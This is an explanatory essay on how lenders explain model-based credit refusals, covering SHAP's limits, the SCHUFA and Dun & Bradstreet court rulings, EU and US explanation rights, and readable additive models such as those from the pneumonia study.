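Switching whole groups keeps balance, limit and utilization consistent with each other. Sudjianto and Burakov use six groups, which require 64 hybrid scores for each reference. They warn that adding up the TreeSHAP values of the single features in a group does not in general give the same result. A large share for revolving credit also does not determine what the letter should say, since the cause may be a high balance, a low limit or both.

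Nair and colleagues discussed several references a lender could use, including the point on the approval line nearest to the applicant, but their own illustration used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line. The letter has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and applicants want to know where they fell short of the standard. A comparison with an excellent customer does not show this. The official interpretation of the US rules also lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method.

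This is a good argument against using the spotless borrower as the reference, but it doesn't determine which borrower to use instead. Take someone with one late payment, a ratio of 0.45 and a two-year history, whom the invented lender approves at 0.168. Late payments account for all of the 1.8 gap between this person and the refused applicant, but for none of the gap between the borderline borrower and the refused applicant. Both references fall within 0.3 log-odds of the cutoff, the width of the band from which Sudjianto and Burakov drew their passing applicants. In their simulation, they average over 50 references for each refused applicant, so no single odd choice can determine the reasons. The average still depends on whether the lender samples from the whole band or prefers people who resemble the applicant.

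### Reasons that change from one run to the next

Even when a lender has settled on a method, repeating the calculation may produce different reasons. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a German credit dataset, in which a neural network confidently classified an applicant as a bad risk. One run of SHAP listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. Another run, with the same model and applicant, listed savings, checking account status and credit history.

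To find out how common this is, Hwang and colleagues trained five kinds of model, including XGBoost, on four datasets with between 392 and 45,960 rows. Each run used 100 reference records, a sample size common in the official SHAP tutorials. They computed every explanation five times, drawing new reference records each time, and compared every pair of results. Separately, they retrained the models with different random seeds and kept the explanation settings fixed. Explanations varied widely across datasets and models, even for confident predictions. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than redrawing the references on the small datasets, and less on the large ones.

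Hwang and colleagues found that two sets of attributions could be numerically close even though their top-ranked features differed. A refusal letter gives the ranking without the numbers, so comparing only the numbers can miss a change in the reasons the applicant receives. Replacing the random references with a few cluster centres made the runs more alike, but the explanations could then differ sharply from those based on the full training data.

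These experiments used Kernel SHAP and a similar sampling method, so they don't measure how much TreeSHAP varies. The German data have 16 features, so there are 65,536 possible sets of features, of which the estimator sampled at most 1,024. TreeSHAP would remove the randomness that comes from sampling sets, but a lender that draws new references at random for each run would still get different attributions. The lender could use one fixed list of references for everyone. That would make the reasons repeatable, but they would still depend just as much on who is on the list.

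Boosting adds another problem when two features are correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that later trees are more likely to use whichever feature the first trees used, because the remaining errors slightly favour it. The SHAP values then concentrate on that feature, although the other would have predicted almost as well.

Their most direct test used simulated data with a group of five correlated features (correlation 0.9) that mattered equally by design. As they added trees to a single model, more and more of the group's importance went to one feature. When they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the SHAP values, the concentration did not increase. They also scored how consistent the feature rankings were across repeated runs. At a correlation of 0.9, the averaged values scored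 about 0.98, the best single model 0.958, and one very large model with about 15,000 trees 0.938. The differences were much bigger on a real dataset of breast tumour measurements, many of which describe the same geometry. There, the best single model scored 0.376 and an average over a varied selection from 200 models scored 0.925. The simpler method of retraining with new seeds and averaging achieved most of that improvement, scoring about 0.86.

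The rankings in this study are global. For an individual refusal, an explanation averaged across models would describe the whole collection, even though the lender used only one of them to make the decision. The lender could avoid this by basing the decision on the models' average score. Because Shapley values add up across models, the averaged attributions would then be exact for that score. A less demanding remedy is to group correlated features, as Sudjianto and Burakov did in the simulation where three boosting programs nearly always gave the same main reason.

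### Two proofs about what attributions leave open

Stable attributions can still mislead a reader about how the model behaves. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that, like SHAP, are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average reference score. It is linear if, in a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect.

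Their theorem concerns a user who sees only the attributions and has to infer how the model responds when one feature changes slightly, for example whether a higher debt ratio would raise or lower the score. If the model may come from a sufficiently flexible class, such as neural networks of reasonable size, the user cannot be sure of doing better than a coin toss. This is because SHAP also depends on the model's behaviour near the references, which may be far from the applicant, so two models can have the same attributions and respond in opposite ways near the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published example of the mistaken inference, a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

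Although the theorem is a worst-case result and a bank's model is not designed to fool anyone, Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average across models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. Even the two-tree model shows both errors they warn about. In the comparison with the borderline borrower, the debt ratio has a positive attribution, but raising it from 0.45 to 0.60 would not change the score. Late payments have zero attribution, but reducing them to one would reverse the decision. As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model many times with altered inputs, which is simple for a lender that owns the model.

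Günther and colleagues ask how much a person learns about a model from an explanation. They start with all the models that could have produced the applicant's score, and keep those that would also have produced the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set of models is less able to fit random labels than the original set. SHAP is not informative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for records that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant, so a deep enough tree can give almost any other record any score without changing those values.

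SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth, given enough data points. This result is less reassuring for boosted models because the proof uses at least 2^K data points for trees of depth K, and Luzio's 300 small trees could have a depth of up to 1,200 when written as a single tree.

For models that add up one separate curve per feature, SHAP recovers exactly what each feature contributes compared with its average contribution, yet Günther and colleagues prove that it is still uninformative if the curves are trees that can be arbitrarily jagged. An applicant might correctly learn that a ratio of 0.45 added 0.8 to the score and still know nothing about what a ratio of 0.44 would add. To find out, the applicant needs either a guarantee that the curve is smooth or an explanation that covers a range of values. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers should provide one or the other,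 and they doubt that current methods could satisfy the EU's AI Act without such additions.

### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

A bank or regulator might hope to settle such questions by measuring which explanation is most faithful to the model. Shanklin and colleagues show with a small example that common measures can contradict each other. Their model has four yes-or-no features and gives a score of 20 when all four are on. Turning off feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, and turning off feature 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. They compare three explanations of the same score, each of which gives every feature a number:

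| Attributions to features 1 to 4 | Two highest features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Points lost if only those two stay on (lower is better) | Points lost if those two go off (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Infidelity is the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict how the score changes if one feature is switched off. The explanation 12, 3, 2, 1 predicts these changes perfectly. But features 1 and 2 add little without the others, so keeping only those two leaves a score of 1. The second explanation does best on sufficiency, which keeps the top features, and the third does best on comprehensiveness, which removes them. Any two of the three measures rank some pair of explanations in opposite order.

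Shanklin and colleagues do not consider any of the measures faulty. "Features 1 and 2 are important" could mean that the score would fall without them or that they are enough to keep it high. When features interact, only one of these claims may be true. Someone has to decide what an explanation is meant to claim before anyone can test its accuracy.

They apply this to refusal letters, using an invented applicant. A short credit history and high utilization together add 4 to the applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything without the other. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and utilization, so a letter listing the two largest factors names delinquency and inquiries. Yet removing the high utilization alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than removing either of the named factors. If the utilization figure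 were a reporting error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

An alternative is to rank factors by how much the score drops when each one alone changes, but this can also fail. If a model adds a single penalty when at least one of two factors is bad, and both are bad, changing only one leaves the penalty in place. The ranking would therefore attribute the penalty to neither factor, while Shapley values would divide it between them. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of method open, which seems right, because a letter meant to help people find errors needs a different ranking from one meant to divide responsibility for the score.

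### Questions that attributions can answer

Shapley values do give guarantees once the model and the reference are fixed. They add up to the exact gap between the two scores, so a lender cannot leave part of the gap unexplained. Features that play identical roles get equal shares. In the interventional version, a feature that the model doesn't use gets zero, so an auditor who finds a nonzero value for the postcode knows that the model uses it. A value of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature, as the late payments showed. With TreeSHAP and a recorded list of references, the auditor can also repeat the calculation and get the same numbers.

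These guarantees are enough to answer a question such as "Which parts of this record account for the difference from the applicants who narrowly passed?" or to help a developer understand why a model gave two similar people very different scores. Comparing an applicant with those who passed improves the explanation because it relates the difference to the standard for approval.

Sudjianto and Burakov propose conditional weight of evidence, which measures how much one part of the record reveals about the risk of default when the rest is already known. Shapley values of the score don't measure this. Suppose 10% of people with the applicant's payment history, inquiries and other data default, but 20% of those who also use revolving credit as the applicant does. The odds of default rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, a factor of 2.25, and the natural logarithm of that factor, 0.81, is the evidence from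 revolving credit. Unlike the traditional weight of evidence, the conditional version can differ between two people with the same utilization.

The measure can identify a weak reason. Utilization, for example, may contribute a lot to the score gap but add little information about the risk, because late payments already indicate the same financial trouble. In the simulation, where the true values were known, the best estimates came from a second model trained to predict the full model's probabilities without the features in question. These estimates were accurate for strong effects but less reliable for weak ones, and the method needs an accurate full model. Sudjianto and Burakov say the result isn't a reason for a refusal, because it doesn't compare the applicant with an approved one. It may be more useful to a credit analyst checking whether a stated reason has much to do with risk.

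To show a refused applicant what to change, a lender can add tested counterfactuals to the letter. The applicant could learn that late payments and a short history account for most of the difference between their score and that of a borrower with a clean record, and that the lender would approve the same application with another year of history and a debt ratio below 0.40. The lender can check the second statement by scoring just one altered record.

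## The SCHUFA and Dun &amp; Bradstreet cases and the legal right to an explanation

In the European Union (EU), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the main law that determines whether a refused applicant can demand an explanation, and from whom. Article 22 prohibits, with exceptions, decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under Article 15(1)(h), someone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation doesn't define "decision" or "meaningful", and courts have worked out much of their meaning in disputes over credit scores.

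### When a credit score counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a private company that rates the creditworthiness of people in Germany for banks, landlords and other businesses. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered SCHUFA's scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her access to her data and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

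If that was right, nobody owed OQ an explanation, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the lender, which had received only the score, could not explain how it was calculated. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether creating the score could itself be an automated decision.

On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled that creating a credit score can itself be a decision under the GDPR. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, because they wanted to avoid a gap in protection between the company that knows the method and the company that refuses the loan. They relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The ruling therefore covers scores on which the recipient "draws strongly". If a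 bank gives a score only slight weight among many other factors, creating that score is not a decision in this sense.

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), a legal commentary, notes that this was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The consequences go beyond explanations, because a score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. The Wiesbaden court doubted that existing German law was enough, because it regulated how businesses use scores but not how credit agencies create them.

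The CJEU's judgment does not specify what type of model SCHUFA used. It mentions only "mathematical and statistical procedures" that assign a person to a group with similar characteristics and predict that the person will behave as the group did. That description would fit either a simple points formula or boosted trees. Blasek (2025), in slides for a German conference, counts more than 250 criteria across six scores for different industries, and quotes a description of over 100 of them as partly hard to explain. The number of criteria may have contributed to the lack of explanation, but SCHUFA cited secrecy when it withheld the factors and weights from OQ.

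### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

The next case began when a mobile operator in Austria refused to conclude or extend a phone contract for €10 a month with a customer known as CK, because an automated assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company sued, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it had not already told her. It lost in October 2019, and the judgment became final. When CK tried to have the judgment enforced, the City of Vienna refused on the ground that the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the judgment.

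According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company told her that certain socio-demographic data went into her score with "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her because of poor credit standing.

The Viennese court that heard her next claim asked an expert what a proper answer would contain. The expert listed material that would have let anyone recompute the score: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data lead to the same value. The company would also have to provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

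In its judgment of 27 February 2025, however, the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result, so that they can express their view and contest the decision under Article 22(3). The company must therefore describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", briefly and in plain language, so that the person can understand which data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, but the complexity of the calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it.

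A lender that uses boosted trees therefore can't print Luzio's 4,800 leaves and call that an explanation, nor can it refuse to explain because nobody could follow them. A post hoc method can help it explain the decision, but "actually applied" seems to require an explanation that is faithful to the model as well as clearly worded.

The judges also suggested that the Viennese court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it told CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the judges did not require this form or specify which variations a company has to report. The expert's examples of CK's data were her date of birth, address and sex. Learning that a man, or someone ten years older, would have got the contract might help her complain of discrimination, but it would not help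 her apply again.

CK also has a right to the assessment that led to the refusal. If the Viennese court confirms that it differed from the one she received, the company must explain how it arrived at that result. It is less clear how she could verify the explanation, because the expert's list of comparison scores would contain other people's data and the formula may be a trade secret. A company that claims protection on either ground must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a member state cannot decide the outcome of this weighing in advance.

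This is a reasonable compromise for a company with a valuable formula, but the person best placed to check whether an explanation is faithful may then be a judge or an official, with an expert's help. It can also take a long time. When the CJEU ruled, CK was still arguing about what the company had to disclose to her, more than five years after the Austrian court found in her favour.

### Who won the SCHUFA judgments of October 2026

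On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH) applied these rulings to four claims against SCHUFA. Each claimant had received a letter in 2023 that listed the stored data and the scores sent to businesses in the previous twelve months. A table gave each score's date, rating level and probability of payment, and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or the length of the credit history. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the scores. Presse Augsburg's *Bundesgerichtshof hebt Urteil zu Schufa-Auskunftspflichten auf* reports that the regional courts dismissed the claims and the appeal court then partly allowed them. The appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Dresden, ordered SCHUFA in October 2025 to disclose, among other things, how it weighted the main criteria.

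SCHUFA won its appeals in all four cases. Citing the written reasons, Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the BGH set aside everything Dresden had decided against SCHUFA and sent the cases back for a new hearing. Article 15(1)(h) applies only if the score was decisive for a decision that significantly affected the person, and the Dresden judges had not established this for each claimant. Someone with a poor score who has never been refused anything has no claim under this provision.

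However, SCHUFA lost on several points of law. It had argued that explaining how it weighs data would reveal a protected algorithm, but the BGH rejected this as a general defence. If a score did decide whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed those ratings against each other. Rijo's account also lists six higher regional courts that, according to the BGH, had demanded too much proof from consumers.

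The proof matters because a refused applicant rarely knows how the bank reached its decision. Under the new rule, the applicant need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a business and that an unfavourable decision followed at about the same time. The courts then presume that the score was decisive. *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026) notes that SCHUFA can still rebut the presumption. It could probably do so, for instance, with evidence that the bank refused because of the applicant's income. In January, another higher regional court, OLG Bamberg, had set a much stricter test. Its decision, *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), held that Article 22 applies only if the automated decision takes legal effect directly, without a third party exercising its own judgment in between.

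The BGH also considered the 2023 letters inadequate. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) notes that their inadequacy matters only if the Dresden court finds that a claimant has the right to an explanation. According to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026), SCHUFA welcomed the ruling as confirming the central points of its practice. That reading is fair for people who have not had a refusal, but it is hard to reconcile with the BGH's view of the letters.

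The Dresden court now has to examine each score separately, and the claimants must reword two requests that the BGH found too vague. It is doubtful whether they can demand an explanation of their "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers. No bank receives that score, so it is hard to see how it could have determined a decision.

The German news report *SCHUFA-Urteil* notes that it is also undecided how detailed the explanation must be. A lower court, the regional court in Bayreuth, Bavaria, had already tried to answer this precisely. In *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), it ordered a credit agency to state, for each item of data, what the claimant's score would have been without it. If removing several similar items one at a time did not change the score, the agency had to state the score without all of them.

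The two-tree model shows why the second part is necessary. The refused applicant had three late payments, and removing any one of them would have left the score at 0.2. Without all three, the score would have been -1.6, a default probability of 0.168, and the application would have been approved. But the order groups only similar items, so an explanation could still omit a single penalty that either of two different factors triggers, like the one Shanklin and colleagues describe.

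Such an order is also much easier to follow with a points formula than with boosted trees. In a formula, leaving out an item means leaving out its points. A tree that compares the debt ratio with 0.40 has to send the applicant left or right, so whoever carries out the court order would again have to choose a reference by deciding what "without the debt ratio" means. The program could use the branch it learned for missing values or fill in the ratio of an average borrower, and the results may differ.

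### SCHUFA's points score of March 2026

While these cases were pending, SCHUFA introduced a score that is much easier to explain. Since 17 March 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?*, SCHUFA has awarded points for twelve criteria, including the age of the person's oldest bank contract and oldest credit card, any payment problems, and the status of their loans. Scores range from 100 to 999, and 779 or more puts someone in the highest class. Anyone with fewer than 100 points is rated "insufficient" and gets no score.

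A consumer can add up the points and see which criterion lost them the most, without Shapley values. In form, the new score is a readable model, like the points formula for the clinic. Blasek records SCHUFA's own account that its move towards transparency began in 2022, before the CJEU ruled, and took inspiration from a 2018 report by the government's consumer advisers. The litigation may have added pressure. The new score weakens any claim that useful credit scoring requires 250 secret criteria, though its existence doesn't show how well it predicts compared with the old one.

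SCHUFA plans to keep the old scores in use until the end of 2028, so a bank could still refuse someone in 2027 based on a score that nobody can calculate by adding up points. The new points also explain only SCHUFA's part of a bank's decision. SCHUFA holds no information on income, for example, but a bank usually asks for it and may combine it with the SCHUFA score in its own model. The bank could then refuse an applicant with 800 points for reasons that the points do not explain.

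### Newer European rights

Under Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, consumers can demand human intervention from a lender whose assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. This includes the right to a clear explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers can also express their views and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. These rights apply even when the processing isn't the sole basis of the decision, so a lender can't avoid them by having an employee approve the model's recommendation.

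Germany is using the law that implements the directive to regulate credit agencies as well. A draft section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act is intended to provide legal certainty after the CJEU's ruling on SCHUFA. Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, doubts that it will, pointing in particular to an absolute ban on using address data. Reuters reports that the new law obliges SCHUFA to explain its methods transparently, whether or not a person has lost a contract because of the score.

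That would remove the condition on which the four claimants lost for now. At the hearing in June, their lawyer, Axel Rinkler, argued that explanations have a preventive function because people should be able to find a mistake in their score before it leads to a loan refusal, as dpa-AFX's *Bundesgerichtshof prüft Transparenz beim Schufa-Score* reports. The BGH had to decide under the old law, but someone who asks for an explanation after 20 November should no longer have to wait for a refusal.

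Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides another right to an explanation. If a decision has a significant adverse effect on a person, they can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Credit scoring counts as a high-risk use under the Act. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so in lending it will probably be a fallback to the GDPR and the credit directive.

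It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems on this list to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, which suggests that the delay doesn't affect it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. A lender could argue that, until those rules apply, its system doesn't count as high-risk and it owes no explanation under Article 86.

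### The United States asks for reasons, not logic

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant how to obtain them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The duty applies regardless of how much of the decision was automated, so the applicant doesn't have to establish who made the decision or whether a machine made it alone, questions that occupied the European courts for years.

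Under the official interpretation, however, the lender need not explain in the letter how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. A refused American gets a short list of factors, while a German consumer who wins under the GDPR should learn how the credit agency weighed the types of data against each other.

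In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, published a circular stating that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. It also warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents. It argued that agencies should issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance, and should not use it to create obligations outside formal rulemaking. Critics said the withdrawal removed a clear public warning to lenders that they cannot blame the algorithm. The duty to give specific reasons still applies because it is in the regulation itself. A lender that uses boosted trees and can't say why it refused an applicant is still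 in breach, but it now has less reason to expect the CFPB to pursue it.

A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 made a larger change by removing the effects test from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could count as discrimination if it harmed a protected group much more than others without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended this. The CFPB mainly argued that the Act prohibits discrimination on the basis of characteristics such as race or sex but lacks the language about effects found in some other civil rights laws. Consumer and civil rights groups replied that Congress had endorsed the test in the 1970s, and that models can unintentionally disadvantage a group through correlated features.

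The critics' second point is especially relevant to boosted trees. Letters to individual applicants can't make up for the loss of the effects test, because even accurate letters don't reveal that a model refuses one group too often. An auditor could still find such a pattern by comparing many applicants, but the comparison has less legal weight without the test.

### What people received when they asked

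The court cases provide some evidence of what explanations look like in practice, though not a fair sample, because people who are satisfied with an explanation don't sue over it. CK received a score that contradicted the decision to refuse her. The four SCHUFA claimants received tables that, in the BGH's view, would not be enough if they have a right to an explanation. Their letters gave a probability and a rating level for every score sent to a business. From these, a claimant could see that SCHUFA considered past defaults a risk, but not how much they had counted compared with everything else.

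In both disputes the company already had the factors and weights and chose not to disclose them, so neither outcome was mainly a failure of explanation methods. The technical problems in the previous section, such as choosing a reference or getting different reasons from different runs, arise only when a company tries to explain a complex model honestly. Courts have barely considered these problems. The Bayreuth order comes closest, but the judges seem to have had a points formula in mind.

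In a representative survey by the comparison website Verivox, cited by dpa-AFX, 55.6% of Germans had never looked up their own score. Someone who wants an explanation after a refusal needs to show that the business received a score shortly before. They can do this with the free copy of their data, which lists the businesses that received a score in the last twelve months. The right of access entitles people to this copy even if they have not been refused anything.

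## The pneumonia study and models built to be readable

The standard argument for readable models, such as SCHUFA's new points score, comes from a mid-1990s medical study in which researchers decided not to use their most accurate model on patients.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a multi-institution study, funded by Cost-Effective HealthCare, that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for people at low risk, also safer. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results in log-odds. On another dataset their AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

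The researchers also tried a program that learns if-then rules. According to one of its rules, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data, although it made no medical sense. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

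The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining without the asthmatics or removing the asthma feature. But they had discovered the problem only because they could read the rules, and they had no way of knowing what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia may also receive intensive care, so a network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

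Testing on held-out patients would not have revealed the danger. Asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive care, so rating them as low-risk improved a model's AUC. External validation would have missed the problem too if the other hospitals treated asthmatics the same way. In slides for a talk on transparent machine learning, Caruana (2017) says that even a hypothetical model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on data from a million patients, would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

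### A constant, some curves and a few tables

Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset with a generalized additive model, which computes a patient's log-odds of dying as

log-odds = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

The constant β₀ is the same for everyone. Each f_j is a curve for one feature, and its height at the patient's value is what that feature adds to the score. Each f_ij is a joint table for two features, used when the effect of one depends on the other. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no tables. The two-tree credit model also fits the formula, since tree B is a curve for credit history and tree A is a joint table for late payments and debt ratio. Luzio's XGBoost model does not fit, because a single tree of depth 4 can combine four or more features.

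The dataset has 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Its 46 features include medical history, laboratory values and findings from chest X-rays. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. They also built models for a much larger dataset, to predict which discharged patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. These are the AUCs:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
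|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive models did best on pneumonia, but all the scores are within 0.02 of each other, so it seems safer to conclude only that making the models readable did not lower the score here. The table does not include a neural network. If the network's earlier lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression still held, it would score about 0.86, level with the additive model with pairs.

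### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

The best-known additive model today is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Amsterdam later chose for detecting welfare fraud. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) credits it to Microsoft Research, which distributes it in the free package InterpretML. Other additive models learn the curves differently. *FlagGAM* (2026) describes neural additive models, for example, which use a small neural network for each feature.

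An EBM learns by gradient boosting, but each tree may use only one feature. The program starts with the constant and fits a small tree to the errors, using only age. Suppose this tree splits at 70 and gives -0.4 to younger patients and +0.5 to older ones. With a learning rate of 0.01, the age curve becomes -0.004 below 70 and +0.005 above. The program then recalculates the errors and fits a tree that uses only the next feature. After the last feature, it returns to age, where the best split may now be at 66, and repeats this process for thousands of rounds.

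Because the age trees use only age, the program can add them up into a single curve with many small steps and then discard the trees. It couldn't do this with ordinary boosted trees, which mix features. Training in tiny steps also helps with correlated features, because it tends to divide a shared effect among them. With large steps, most of the effect could go to whichever feature came first.

After fitting the curves, the program looks for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining errors. Caruana and colleagues, who used an earlier version of the method, kept the best ten of the 1,035 possible pairs in the pneumonia data. They chose the number of pairs by cross-validation (repeated tests on held-out parts of the training data). They also trained on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results. The variation between the resamples provides error bars for each curve.

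Finally, the program shifts each curve up or down so that its average over the training patients is zero, and adjusts the constant to compensate. A value above zero then means more risk than average, and deleting a curve doesn't make the predictions too high or too low overall.

### Reading and editing a curve

Take an invented pneumonia model with a constant of -2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death, and three curves simple enough to write down:

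- Age adds -0.3 below 50, -0.1 from 50 to 69, +0.2 from 70 to 84, and +0.4 from 85.
- Blood urea nitrogen, which rises when the kidneys fail, adds -0.2 below 30, +0.3 from 30 to 49, and +0.8 from 50.
- Asthma adds -0.45 if the patient has it and +0.05 if not.

A 78-year-old asthmatic with a urea level of 35 scores -2.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 - 0.45 = -2.15, a risk of 0.104. If the hospital admits everyone above 0.12, it sends this patient home. The same patient without asthma would score -1.65, a risk of 0.161, and would be admitted. A reader can see why without Shapley values, because in a sum of separate curves each feature contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which the features are added.

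A doctor who notices the asthma curve can delete it. The patient's score then becomes -1.7, a risk of 0.154, and the hospital admits the patient. The doctor could also redraw the curve so that asthma adds 0.5, which gives a risk of 0.231. The data cannot determine the right height for the curve, since they contain few asthmatics who went without intensive care. Dropping asthma from the data and training again would be less reliable than deleting the curve, because the real dataset also records wheezing and chronic lung disease, and the new model could learn part of the same pattern from them.

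Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern in their own model, along with two similar ones that the earlier study had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably because these patients got earlier or more aggressive treatment. The heart rate curve exposed a quirk in the data. For 91% of patients, the recorded rate was 0, meaning that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the curve's shape across the normal range wasn't based on any patients.

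But a curve shows only an association, even when it looks like a medical finding. The predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect changes in people's activity or insurance after retirement, and that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but the second jump could also be an artefact of the model.

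Correlated features make the curves harder to interpret. Blood urea nitrogen and creatinine both reflect kidney function. If they always rose together, a model that gave +0.8 to urea and nothing to creatinine would make the same predictions as one that gave +0.4 to each. But a doctor reading the first model would think creatinine didn't matter. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining can change the curves of the others. The arithmetic behind a prediction is still exact, but how the model divides the score between related features is partly arbitrary.

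The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a doctor could look through in an afternoon. The readmission model has 4,456. Checking them all at one minute each would take 74 hours, and few hospitals would do it. Caruana and colleagues sort the terms by how much they add to one patient's risk, and say that often fewer than 100 matter. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top terms were counts of earlier hospital stays, followed by large amounts of an antibiotic and a heart drug. The sorted list explains the prediction well, but it doesn't replace the check that caught the asthma problem, because a harmful curve that lowers risk would be near the bottom of the list. Mumuni and Mumuni call additive models highly interpretable only if their curves are few and smooth.

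### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She reasons that an explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong for some people, and they can't tell that theirs is wrong.

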